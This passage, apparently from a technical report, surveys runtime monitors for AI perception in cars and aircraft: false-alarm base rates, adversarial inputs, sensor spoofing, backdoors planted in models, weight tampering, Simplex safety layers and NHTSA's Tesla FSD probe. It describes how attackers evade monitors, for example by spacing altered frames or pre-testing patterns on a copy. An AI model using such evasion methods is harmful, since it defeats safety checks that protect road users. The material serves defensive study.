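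| Scene | Target false-alarm rate on safe frames | Unsafe frames caught | Alarms that were justified | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, with cars cutting in | 5% | 47.0% | 20.4% | 2.31 s |
| Highway, with cars cutting in | 1% | 17.6% | 30.9% | 2.03 s |
| Intersection without protected turns | 5% | 76.3% | 56.3% | 2.48 s |
| Intersection without protected turns | 1% | 54.3% | 79.4% | 2.07 s |

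A car that brakes at 7 m/s² loses about 58 km/h in 2.3 seconds, so these warnings could prevent many collisions or make them much less severe. But the averages exclude collisions the monitor missed, and a warning counts only after three alarms in a row. For comparison, a simple time-to-collision calculation gave average warnings of 1.22 and 1.31 seconds at the 5 per cent setting.

The test scenes were also unusually dangerous. A quarter of the highway runs and about half of the intersection runs ended in a collision. Collisions are far rarer on ordinary roads, so a much smaller share of the alarms would be justified there.

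*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested two monitors on 50 minutes of recorded real driving. Four AI planners proposed paths for the car, and a dangerous episode began when a proposed path would have come within a metre of another road user. The better monitor detected between 34 and 54 per cent of these episodes, depending on the planner, while raising one false alarm every two minutes. When it detected between 71 and 84 per cent, it raised one every 30 seconds.

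Drivers would be unlikely to tolerate a car that braked for no reason every two minutes. Xiong and colleagues note that 50 minutes of driving is too short to measure a more acceptable false alarm rate, such as one per hour.

They also connected the monitor to the brakes in a simulator, where it cut one planner's collision rate from 63.9 to 23.7 per cent. The benefit was smallest in head-on situations, where the rate fell from 85.2 to 55.6 per cent. The test shows that the alarms can prevent collisions, but it does not measure unnecessary braking in normal traffic because every simulated scene was dangerous by design.

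Results at more acceptable false-alarm rates are weak. *BATON* (2026) tests how well models predict changes of control between a driver and the car's automation in everyday driving. At one false alarm per hour, the best models predicted 2 to 28 per cent of the changes, depending on the task. Model errors do not cause all of these changes, so the figures are only a rough guide to how well a monitor would detect such errors.

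Objects that the detector misses altogether are especially difficult for a monitor to catch. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, monitored the internal activity of a network that finds objects in lidar data from real drives. The network missed at least one road user near the path ahead in 15 per cent of the test frames. When set to catch half of these frames, their best monitor raised false alarms on 24 per cent of the frames without such a miss, and when set to catch 95 per cent, it raised false alarms on 76 per cent.

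A monitor that used only the detector's highest confidence score did worse than chance at flagging frames with a missed object. Those frames tended to contain more objects, so at least one detected object was likely to get a high score.

### When errors are rare

Test sets usually contain far more errors than normal operation does, which makes alarms look more reliable than they would be in service. If p is the share of frames on which the model is wrong, d the share of those errors that the monitor catches, and f its false-alarm rate on the other frames, the probability that an alarm is correct is

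P(error | alarm) = dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

Suppose the model is wrong on one frame in 10,000, and the monitor catches 95 per cent of errors with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Such a monitor would be much better than any described above. In a million frames, the model makes 100 errors, and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms on the other 999,900 frames. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.94 per cent, are correct. At ten frames a second, a false alarm would come every ten seconds on average.

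For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 frames. Catching more errors would hardly help, because even if the monitor caught every error, only 0.99 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

The monitor in this example is still useful because, among the frames it accepts, the error rate falls from one in 10,000 to about one in 198,000. Whether the false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after each one. The system can tolerate many of them if the aircraft only ignores one frame and waits for the next, but it is unusable if each alarm makes the pilot abandon the landing.

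### Combining several frames

The usual remedy for the base-rate problem is to raise an alarm only after the monitor rejects several frames in a row. Suppose a lasting error affects one in 10,000 groups of three successive frames, and the monitor raises an alarm only if it rejects all three frames in a group. If its mistakes are independent from frame to frame, the false-alarm rate falls from 1 per cent of frames to one in a million groups. The monitor still catches 0.95³, or 86 per cent, of the errors, and about 99 per cent of its alarms are correct.

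Independence is a poor assumption for a camera, because successive frames share the same sunlight, dirt on the lens and view of the ground. Suppose instead that false alarms occur only in low sun, which affects 2 per cent of frames, and that half of those frames raise one. The average false-alarm rate is still 1 per cent. But the chance of three false alarms in a row is now 0.02 × 0.5³, or one in 400 groups of three frames, and only about 3 per cent of the alarms are correct.

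This calculation still treats the frames as independent while the sun is low. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for perception in cars, makes a similar assumption about errors caused by rain or snow, but only within those conditions. Engineers therefore need to estimate error rates separately for each condition instead of multiplying one overall average.

Filtering over time can remove brief false alarms. *LSRE* (2025) tested a monitor on 30 minutes of normal simulated driving, and a filter reduced its false alarms from 8.29 to 0.98 per cent of frames. At ten frames a second, that would still leave about 350 falsely flagged frames an hour. The recording contained no dangerous events, so the test could not measure how many real warnings the filter would delay or remove.

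In other tests, waiting for several alarms in a row did lower the detection rate. On the highway scenes, the monitor built by Cheng, Briand and Xie detected 81 per cent of collisions when one alarm was enough, at the 5 per cent setting. When they required ten alarms in a row, it detected only 35 per cent. Uber's one-second delay before braking in the Tempe crash was a similar compromise.

A monitor can instead learn from the sequence of frames, but the gain may be small. Yatbaz and colleagues compared a monitor that uses one lidar frame with one that uses four. With four frames, the probability that the monitor gives a bad frame a higher risk score than a good one rose from 0.686 to 0.704, where 0.5 is chance. In a related version, nearly all the improvement came from the second frame, and extending the window to 3.5 seconds added very little.

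*Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) presents a test that gathers evidence over a whole video. Such tests keep a running score that starts at 1, rises when tracking looks poor and falls when it looks good. If the score does not tend to grow while tracking is sound, the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 per cent, however long the video lasts. In the experiments, most alarms came soon after the failure. However, the steadiest version calculated tracking quality from the object's true position, which a vehicle in operation would not have.

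Brief errors often matter less than these frame counts suggest. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle that its perception sometimes failed to detect. The car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate, as long as each gap in detection was short. Raising the detection rate above about 75 per cent did not prevent more collisions. A monitor can therefore ignore many errors that last a single frame, but it needs to catch the long ones, which are the most likely to come from a lasting condition that also causes the monitor to make errors.

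## Can monitoring detect attacks on the model?

A monitor's detection rate for ordinary errors is a poor predictor of its detection rate for attacks, because an attacker can choose errors that the monitor misses. Suppose a monitor detects 95 per cent of errors in a test set, and an attacker with a copy of the monitor prepares 50 misleading patterns. If each pattern has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. The attacker can test the patterns on the copy beforehand and use only one that passes, so the detection rate in the real attack may be zero.

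Attackers can also repeat whatever works. Low sun doesn't become more common because a monitor handles it badly, but a successful attack probably will.

*SoK* (2026), an overview of attacks on the perception of self-driving cars, lists 20 methods, including stickers, specially shaped objects, and light, sound or radio signals aimed at the sensors. Other attacks target the model itself, during training or in storage. What a monitor can observe depends on where the attacker interferes.

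| Attack | What the attacker changes | Evidence a monitor can look for | What may escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted input | The scene or the picture | Disagreement with another model, another sensor or earlier pictures | An input that misleads both sides of the comparison |
| False sensor signal | The signal that a sensor receives | Conflict with other sensors | False values within the normal sensor error |
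| Planted behaviour | The model's training | Unusual internal activity when a trigger appears | A trigger that causes normal-looking activity |
| Altered model | The stored weights or the copy in memory | A mismatch with a reference copy | Damage already present in the reference |

### Crafted inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often only slightly, to make a model fail. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) altered 1,000 driving pictures, changing each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. One object detector's score on a standard accuracy measure fell from 30.2 to 0.18 out of 100.

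Their monitor compares an object detector with a segmentation model, which outlines each object's pixels. Two detections match if they overlap enough and have the same class. If m detections match, and the models find N₁ and N₂ objects, the consistency score is

C = 2m / (N₁ + N₂).

For example, if one model finds ten objects, the other finds eight, and six match, C is 0.67. For one pair of models, the average C was 0.91 on ordinary pictures and at most 0.1 when the attack targeted either model alone.

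In all 30 pairs of models, the probability that an altered picture looked more suspicious than an ordinary one was above 0.85, and it reached 0.999 for the best pairs. The best pairs had similar designs. An attack on one model also disrupted the other, but it made the two models report different objects. But similar models are worse at catching ordinary errors, because both may mistake the same taxiway for a runway.

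Chen and colleagues also built an attack that tries to mislead both models in the same way. It raised the consistency score to 0.52, and the probability of ranking an altered picture as more suspicious fell to 0.95. That is still high, but it applies only to this attack, which they acknowledge could be improved.

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) check consistency over time as well as between cameras. Their monitor is a small neural network that examines pictures from three overlapping cameras and the pictures those cameras took 0.05 seconds earlier. They tested it in the CARLA simulator on blur, on coloured strips like those electromagnetic interference causes, and on faint changes that make a model detect objects that aren't there. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly.

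The monitor achieved this perfect result on the same three attacks it had been trained on, and the simulated attacker didn't know about it. An out-of-distribution method trained only on ordinary pictures could distinguish blurred pictures from ordinary ones, but not pictures altered by the other two attacks. The test samples also included only 1,780 ordinary pictures. Even if these were independent, seeing no false alarms among them would be consistent with a false-alarm rate of 0.17 per cent, which at 20 checks a second would mean a false alarm about every 30 seconds.

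Sahu and colleagues also found that blurring every picture on one simulated route cut a driving system's score from 100 to 0.13, and that blurring only every eleventh picture cut it to 36. A monitor that raises an alarm only after three bad pictures in a row would miss the second attack. Such a rule is suited to filtering out brief accidental errors, but an attacker who knows about it can evade it by spacing out the altered pictures.

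A different type of sensor provides stronger evidence, because a pattern that misleads a camera may have no effect on lidar. But the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes 3D-printed objects that misled a camera and lidar together, and a later study that attacked camera, lidar and radar with a single object. So sensors that fail independently in bad weather may still fail together in an attack.

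### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that rejecting a misleading picture and classifying it correctly are closely linked tasks, even though rejecting it seems easier. This link is a reason to doubt very good detection results.

Here a "detector" is a classifier that can also reject a picture. It is robust at distance ε if it classifies the original picture x correctly and, for every altered version within distance ε, either gives the right class or rejects it. Tramèr uses such a detector to build a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2 without rejecting anything:

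1. Run the detector on the picture received, x̂. If it gives a class, use that class.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and use the class of that picture.

The search always succeeds, because the original picture x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other picture x′ first, but that picture cannot be far from the original:

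d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

The detector is robust at distance ε, so any class it gives to x′ is correct. Conversely, a similar argument lets us build a detector robust at distance ε from a classifier robust at distance ε/2.

Tramèr applied the proof to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. One detector's results on small photographs implied 75 per cent accuracy against changes of size 1.45, while the best classifier then known achieved 30 per cent. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, rather than attacks designed to evade them, and other researchers later broke many of these detectors.

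The search in step 2 would take far too long to run, so the proof is mainly useful for checking whether a claim is plausible. It doesn't show that detection is impossible. It also requires a distance measure that obeys the inequality above. The usual measure for a sticker, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, doesn't obey it, so the proof doesn't directly cover doctored road signs.

The result is also not discouraging for a monitor with a second sensor that the attacker cannot influence. Reliable extra information makes classification easier too, so good detection with such a sensor would not imply an implausible breakthrough in classification. This is a reason to prefer independent sensors to more elaborate tests on a single image.

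### False sensor signals

An attacker can also send false signals to a sensor (spoofing). A satellite receiver may then report a wrong position even though the receiver and the model both work correctly. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) compares satellite positions with readings from the car's own sensors and sets the alarm threshold at the largest difference seen in normal driving. This avoids false alarms on the data used to set the threshold, but an attacker can stay below the threshold. For example, if the difference reaches 10 metres in normal driving, a false shift of 8 metres may go undetected.

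Larger contradictions are easier to find. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) uses a model that interprets camera images and motion data together. When false satellite data showed a stationary car as moving, two versions of the monitor detected every case. In another attack, which required recognising that the car was moving, one version succeeded on 53 of 60 clips and the other on 56.

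*D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) reports that, across two test sequences, its lidar monitor caught 97 per cent of attacks and 96 per cent of its alarms were correct. After an alarm, the vehicle navigated by its motion sensors, which kept the position error from growing quickly. The share of correct alarms would be much lower in ordinary driving, where attacks are rare.

On the landing aircraft, a false satellite position would disagree with the position calculated from the runway's corners. The disagreement reveals a problem but not which source is wrong. For a short time, motion sensors can help identify which one is wrong.

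An attacker inside a vehicle's internal network can send false messages without touching a sensor. Ranjbar and colleagues describe INDRA, a monitor that learns the normal pattern of messages and flags sequences it cannot reconstruct. It detected over 80 per cent of many kinds of attack, with a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent. Even that rate may be too high for a network that carries messages continuously.

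### Behaviour planted during training

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model, usually during training, and that a particular trigger activates. A runway detector with a backdoor might work normally until a certain marking appears beside the runway. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger.

More thorough tests may not reveal a backdoor either. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient test of its answers reveals it. For some simple types of model, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who can examine all the weights and training data.

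A runtime monitor has one advantage over a tester because it can examine the model when the trigger appears. *TMT* (2026) tests such a monitor on robot controllers that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The monitor learns from normal runs and has two parts. One checks whether the model's internal representation of the input looks normal, and the other predicts how that representation should change from one layer to the next.

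The researchers fitted the monitor on three simulated tasks and tested it on seven others. The table compares it with two other detectors, ReDiffuser and TrustVLA.

| Effect of the trigger | Triggered runs caught by TMT | Normal runs with a false alarm from TMT | Caught by ReDiffuser | Caught by TrustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupts the task | 100% | 0.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Redirects the robot to another goal | 83.4% | 8.6% | 15.1% | 18.0% |
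| Opens the gripper | 73.6% | 0% | 22.8% | 0.4% |

All three monitors detect the disrupted task, probably because the robot's behaviour becomes obviously abnormal. Redirection is harder to detect because reaching for an object and grasping it are normal actions, even when the robot has the wrong goal. A developer who tested TrustVLA only on the backdoor that disrupts the task would have badly overestimated how well it detects attacks.

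TMT's results also depend on first catching and confirming an attack on a familiar task, because the monitor chooses which pair of layers to watch only after that. Without the part that watches those layers, it caught 15.2 per cent of the gripper attacks on unfamiliar tasks. If the first attack came during an unfamiliar task, the operator would therefore have much weaker protection than the table suggests.

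On a real robot arm, TMT caught every triggered run in two unfamiliar tasks without a false alarm. A much simpler detector did the same, which suggests that the test was fairly easy.

This approach also has theoretical limits. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) treats detection as a game in which a defender must recognise the trigger when it arrives. It shows, again under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient method can do this for every program of reasonable size. Detection may still work against particular kinds of backdoor.

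*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more hopeful result for defenders when attackers can only supply mislabelled training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the same rule. However, a defender may have no such examples before the first attack. The result also doesn't cover attackers who set the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers used in training, as Goldwasser and colleagues' attacker does.

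Goldwasser and colleagues analyse another defence, which adds random noise to every input and does not need to detect the attack. The noise can disrupt a trigger that consists of a small change to the input, but the defender must know how large that change can be. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that survives it.

### Altered weights

Changes to a stored model are much easier to detect, because the developer knows the correct weights exactly. The developer runs the model file through a cryptographic hash function, which produces a short code that changes if any part of the file does. The developer then signs the code with a secret key. Before loading the model, the aircraft's computer recalculates the code and checks the signature with the matching public key.

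A valid signature proves that the file is the one the key's holder signed, but not that the model is accurate or free of backdoors. It offers no protection if someone steals the key. An old version with known faults still has a valid signature, so the computer must check the version number separately.

The signature check covers the file when it is loaded, but the weights can change later in memory. A simple checksum can detect accidental changes, and a 32-bit one misses a random change about once in 4.3 billion cases. It is weaker against an attacker, who may be able to make a change that leaves the checksum the same or replace the stored checksum. A cryptographic hash prevents changes that leave the stored value matching, provided the reference hash is kept where the attacker cannot alter it. *ObfusBFA* (2025), which presents a defence against attacks on the weights, cites HASHTAG, a tool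 that uses hashes to check a network's weights during operation.

A computer that hashes 1 gigabyte a second would need a tenth of a second to check a 100-megabyte model, which is the whole interval between two pictures. Checking one hundredth of the weights after each picture would take only a millisecond, but a change could then go unnoticed for up to ten seconds, in which time the aircraft travels 700 metres.

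*BARE-AI* (2026) instead monitors activity counters built into the processor to detect attacks that flip bits in the main memory, where large models have to store their weights. The monitor keeps its own data on the processor chip, in a type of memory that these attacks do not affect. It was at least 93.8 per cent accurate against attackers who knew what it measured and tried to keep the measurements normal. Unlike a hash comparison, this method can give false alarms, because it infers tampering from its effects.

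### Protecting the monitor

An attacker who can change the monitor's thresholds or delete its alarms doesn't need to evade it. The limits stored for box abstraction, for example, need the same protection as the model's weights.

*Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (Abela, Colombo and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with a design called RV-TEE. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a computer that other programs cannot read or alter. In RV-TEE, a separate hardware module holds the secret keys and performs the most sensitive operations. The monitor runs outside this module, on the ordinary part of the computer, where it checks function calls and looks for secret data leaving the module.

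Abela and colleagues consider two levels of attack. In one, an intruder can run a program but lacks administrator rights, so the operating system can keep the monitor in an isolated container. The container added almost nothing to the running time in their tests, but they tested a chat program with artificial pauses, which is far less demanding than a vehicle.

If the intruder gains full control of the computer, the container no longer helps, and the design aims only to preserve evidence. For each log entry, the hardware module uses a fresh piece of a secret key to calculate an authentication code, then overwrites that piece. Investigators keep a copy of the whole key elsewhere. The intruder cannot recover the used pieces, so investigators who check the codes will detect any change to entries written before the takeover.

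The log does not stop the attack, and entries made after the takeover may be false. RV-TEE also checks only how software behaves, not whether a model's answers are right, so a picture crafted to fool the model could get through even a perfectly protected system. By 2023, Abela and colleagues had connected their monitoring tool to the Robot Operating System, a widely used framework for robot software, but had not finished the protected version.

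An attacker who cannot alter the monitor can still set off its alarms on purpose. Someone who repeatedly shows the landing aircraft a suspicious pattern could force one go-around after another, even though the monitor is working as designed.

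## What should the system do when a monitor raises an alarm?

A landing aircraft can respond to an alarm by going around (abandoning the landing), but it also has less drastic options. To choose among them, engineers need to know how long the system can safely continue without the output the monitor rejected and which of its parts still work.

The mildest response is to discard one output. If the monitor rejects a single runway box, the landing software can use the motion sensors to update the last accepted position until the next picture arrives a tenth of a second later. A false alarm then has almost no effect. But the motion sensors' error grows over time, so engineers have to limit how many outputs in a row the software may discard before it takes stronger action.

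| Response | What must still work | Main cost or danger |
|---|---|---|
| Discard one output | A recent good output and motion sensors | The old output goes out of date |
| Slow down | Brakes and a rough view of the road | Drivers behind may not expect it |
| Switch to another sensor or controller | A backup that does not share the fault | The backup usually does less |
| Stop | Brakes and a safe place to stand | The vehicle becomes an obstacle |
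| Hand over to a person | An attentive person and enough time | The person may not understand the situation |

A car can go through these responses in order as the evidence gets worse. An aircraft has fewer choices, because it cannot stop in the air and can slow down only a little. Switching sensors also requires knowing which one is wrong.

### The time budget

A car that travels at speed v, waits for a time τ and then brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of

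D = vτ + v²/(2a)

to stop. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and a braking rate of 6 m/s², braking alone takes 75 metres and five seconds. Each second of delay adds 30 metres. The delay starts when the danger becomes visible to the sensors, so it includes the time the monitor takes to decide.

The table uses assumed delays of 0.2 seconds in total for sensing, computing and building brake pressure, and three seconds for the driver. A distracted driver could take much longer.

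| What happens before the car brakes | Total delay | Distance to stop |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor acts on the first bad picture | 0.2 s | 81 m |
| The monitor waits for three bad pictures in a row | 0.4 s | 87 m |
| The system holds back for one second, as Uber's did | 1.2 s | 111 m |
| A driver takes over after three seconds | 3.2 s | 171 m |

A late response still reduces the damage, but the benefit disappears quickly as the delay grows. If the obstacle is 100 metres away, the car hits it at 7.7 metres per second (28 km/h) with a total delay of one second, and at 20.5 metres per second (74 km/h) with a delay of two seconds.

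Slowing down early is therefore a good response to a doubtful alarm. With a one-second delay, a car at 20 metres per second needs 53 metres to stop, about half of the 105 metres it needs at 30. Slowing down gives the car much more room to respond if the alarm is real, and delays the passengers by a few seconds if it is false.

### Simplex

The best-known design for switching to a backup is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha introduced for control systems. It is a form of runtime assurance, which lets a simple, verifiable component override a complex, unverified one. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes the design's three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple backup controller that engineers can verify, and a monitor that switches to the backup when the system approaches an unsafe region.

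The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent an accident. Suppose the backup only brakes, the monitor checks ten times a second, and the car is approaching a parked lorry at 30 metres per second. The car needs 75 metres to brake from that speed, but switching at 75 metres could be too late because the main controller may accelerate between checks. If it can accelerate at 3 m/s², the car could travel another 3 metres and reach 30.3 metres per second before the next check, and it would need 76.5 metres to brake. The monitor must therefore switch when the gap is still about 79.5 metres, plus an allowance for any delay in the brakes.

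This monitor only has to check whether the car could still stop, not whether the AI model is wrong, so it ignores harmless errors and reacts to a dangerous command whatever the cause. Engineers can also retrain the main controller without verifying the backup again.

But the monitor needs data showing that the lorry is there. If both controllers rely on the same neural network to detect what is on the road, and the network misses the lorry, the backup won't brake for it.

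### When lidar is certain to detect an obstacle

Perception Simplex, an extension of the design by Bansal and other researchers, closes this gap with a second obstacle detector that does not use machine learning. The detector groups lidar points into objects by their geometry. Its designers analysed the algorithm and derived a condition under which it is certain to find an obstacle:

y ≥ kx + b,

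where y is the height of the obstacle, x is its distance, and k and b depend on the sensor and the settings of the algorithm. An obstacle has to be taller to be certain of detection at a greater distance, because the laser beams spread out and fewer of them hit it. Below the line, the detector may still find the obstacle, but nothing guarantees it.

The condition also sets a maximum safe speed. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.3 metres, an obstacle 0.8 metres high is certain to be detected only within (0.8 − 0.3)/0.01 = 50 metres. A car with a one-second delay and braking at 6 m/s² can stop within that distance only at speeds of 19 metres per second or less. At 30 metres per second, the guarantee would cover only obstacles at least 1.35 metres high, which excludes many small children.

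When the lidar detector finds a dangerous obstacle that the neural network has missed, Perception Simplex overrides the network and stops the car. The detector checks only whether an obstacle exists, not what it is. It also has no information about lanes, so the car may brake for something harmless beside the road.

### Letting the two layers cooperate

Bansal and colleagues designed Synergistic Simplex to reduce this unnecessary braking. It adds communication in both directions between the machine-learning layer, which drives the car, and the verified safety layer. In one direction, the safety layer gives the driving software a chance to correct itself before the override:

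1. The machine-learning layer proposes an action.
2. If the action satisfies the safety constraints, the car carries it out.
3. If it does not, the safety layer sends back the constraints, such as the position of the missed obstacle, and requests a new action.
4. If the new action satisfies the constraints, the car carries it out. Otherwise the safety layer applies its own safe action, which is to brake.

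Let S(x) be the set of actions that satisfy the constraints when the car is in state x. The safety theorem guarantees that the action the procedure selects always belongs to S(x). It rests on three assumptions:

- **Sound checking:** the check never approves an action outside S(x).
- **An available safe action:** the car starts in a set of states from which the safety layer always has a safe action, and that action keeps the car within the set.
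- **Valid conditions:** the safety software is operating within the limits for which its designers verified it.

Under these assumptions, the procedure returns a safe action. It can return only the original action, the new action or the safety layer's action. The first two have passed a check that is sound, and the third is safe by the second assumption.

Most of the difficulty therefore lies in meeting the assumptions. The second one states that braking keeps the car in a recoverable state, but it doesn't cover actions that the neural network proposed and the check approved. Engineers have to write constraints that require those actions to keep the car recoverable too, or a permitted action could leave the car in a state where braking no longer works. The theorem also leaves out the time needed to calculate a new action. If that takes 0.2 seconds, a car moving at 30 metres per second travels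 6 metres in that time, so the safety layer must begin the exchange 6 metres earlier.

In the other direction, the safety layer receives the position of the lane boundaries from the neural network. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores the rest. Safety standards normally prohibit a safety layer from using such unverified information, but Bansal and colleagues prove that if lane detection is correct, a failure in obstacle detection alone cannot lead to an unsafe command. They prohibit the safety layer from using any function that feeds the obstacle detector, such as a step that cleans up the sensor data, because a fault there could mislead both the detector and its backup.

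The price appears when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault leads to an unsafe command directly, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does so, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the safety layer. The probability of an unsafe command is then

- f₁ with Perception Simplex,
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex,
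- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no safety layer.

With invented values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, these come to 20, 56 and 92 per cent. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal and point out that neither design guarantees safety when both functions fail. How much the added risk matters depends on how often both fail. They treat the two functions as independent because neither uses the other's output. But in their test system one network computes both from the same camera and lidar data, so low sun could disrupt both at once.

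### Sixty simulated runs

Bansal and colleagues tested three designs in the CARLA driving simulator: the neural network alone, Perception Simplex, and Synergistic Simplex with only the lane information added. They ran each design ten times in each of two scenes, in clear daylight and without other traffic. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present.

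| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex (lane information only) | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

In the first scene, both safety designs stopped the car every time. In the second, no design hit the obstacle, but Perception Simplex stopped the car in nine runs out of ten. Synergistic Simplex used the lane information to release the accelerator instead in most runs, but still stopped the car in three, where the obstacle appeared to stick out slightly into the car's lane.

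That is a large gain in availability, and unlikely to be chance even with only ten runs. The collision results are weaker evidence, because the runs were nearly identical and the true collision rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, after ten runs without a collision. The runs show that the override works as designed in one situation. The argument that it is safe more widely depends on the proof.

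The driving network in CARLA could not accept external constraints, so the researchers tested the request for a new action in another simulator, nuPlan. The car completed 29 of the 39 runs in which there was an undetected obstacle in its lane. It succeeded when the planner began a lane change before the car entered the zone where the safety layer would brake. Nobody has yet tested both directions of communication in one system.

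### Moving obstacles and failed sensors

The guarantees apply only to obstacles that are stationary or, as Bansal and colleagues note, moving away from the car, as on a motorway with a barrier between the two directions. They do not cover crossing pedestrians or oncoming cars. A person who steps off the kerb at 1.5 metres per second is 3 metres into the road two seconds later, while a car at 30 metres per second needs five seconds to stop. The woman in Tempe was crossing the road, so the proof would not have covered her, although a lidar detector might well have found her in time. A car that cuts in from the next lane causes the same problem, even on a motorway, because it can appear well inside the stopping distance.

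The designers also assume that every sensor works. If the lidar fails without warning, the safety layer receives no points from the obstacle and treats the road as clear. Dust or fog can have a similar effect on a working lidar. A system with this kind of safety layer therefore needs a monitor that detects when sensor data is too poor to rely on, and a response that does not depend on those sensors.

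### Tesla's warnings about poor visibility

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), relies on cameras alone, and its response to poor visibility depends heavily on the driver. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system meant to warn the driver when the cameras' view is too poor. On 18 March 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an engineering analysis of this detection system, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles.

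NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. The summary also lists two crashes with injuries but only one injured person, probably because it counts the fatal crash as one of the two. The agency is examining six more incidents that may be related. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how far the cars drove in poor visibility. Tesla also said limits in its data kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting.

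In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either did not detect glare, dust or other common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. So the monitor failed in the same conditions as the model it was supposed to check.

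Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. The update would therefore probably have made no difference to the other six. NHTSA reports that Tesla has also said publicly that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. In March 2026, the agency did not know which cars had the updated system.

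Tesla's fuller defence is not public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), Tesla asked the agency to withhold data on eight incidents because competitors could learn how its software works. Outsiders therefore cannot check Tesla's estimate of three crashes in nine.

NHTSA's questions have become more specific. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), which opened the agency's preliminary investigation, described the problem as a failure "to react appropriately" to poor visibility. By 2026, NHTSA was describing it as a failure to detect the degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July with 24 requests, NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise the condition, to alert the driver and then to switch itself off. The agency also asks whether the car brakes or slows down before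 it hands over, which would give the driver more time.

An alert is useful only if the driver notices it and understands what to do. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA asks why in its letter. A driver who is not looking at the screen can easily miss a silent alert. Based on the circumstances of the nine crashes, NHTSA believes drivers may not have known that the system was impaired or that they were responsible for intervening. NHTSA also quotes Tesla's public claims, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether they are accurate. A driver who believes that claim has little reason to prepare to take over in fog.

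Tesla may have had reason to avoid frequent alerts and braking, since both annoy drivers when unnecessary. In its letter, the agency asks how far reducing false detections caused the system to miss real ones. On the day it sent the letter, the agency closed a separate investigation, begun in 2022, into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), it cited the low hazard that the braking was shown to have caused. This suggests that some needless slowing is acceptable in exchange for a more sensitive monitor, though it does not show that hard braking in dense traffic would be equally harmless.

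The investigation was still open in August 2026. NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the requests, including those about the crashes, the driver alerts and false braking (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The agency must carry out an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, though the analysis does not establish a defect (Chakraborty, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, 2026).

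### The Cruise collision

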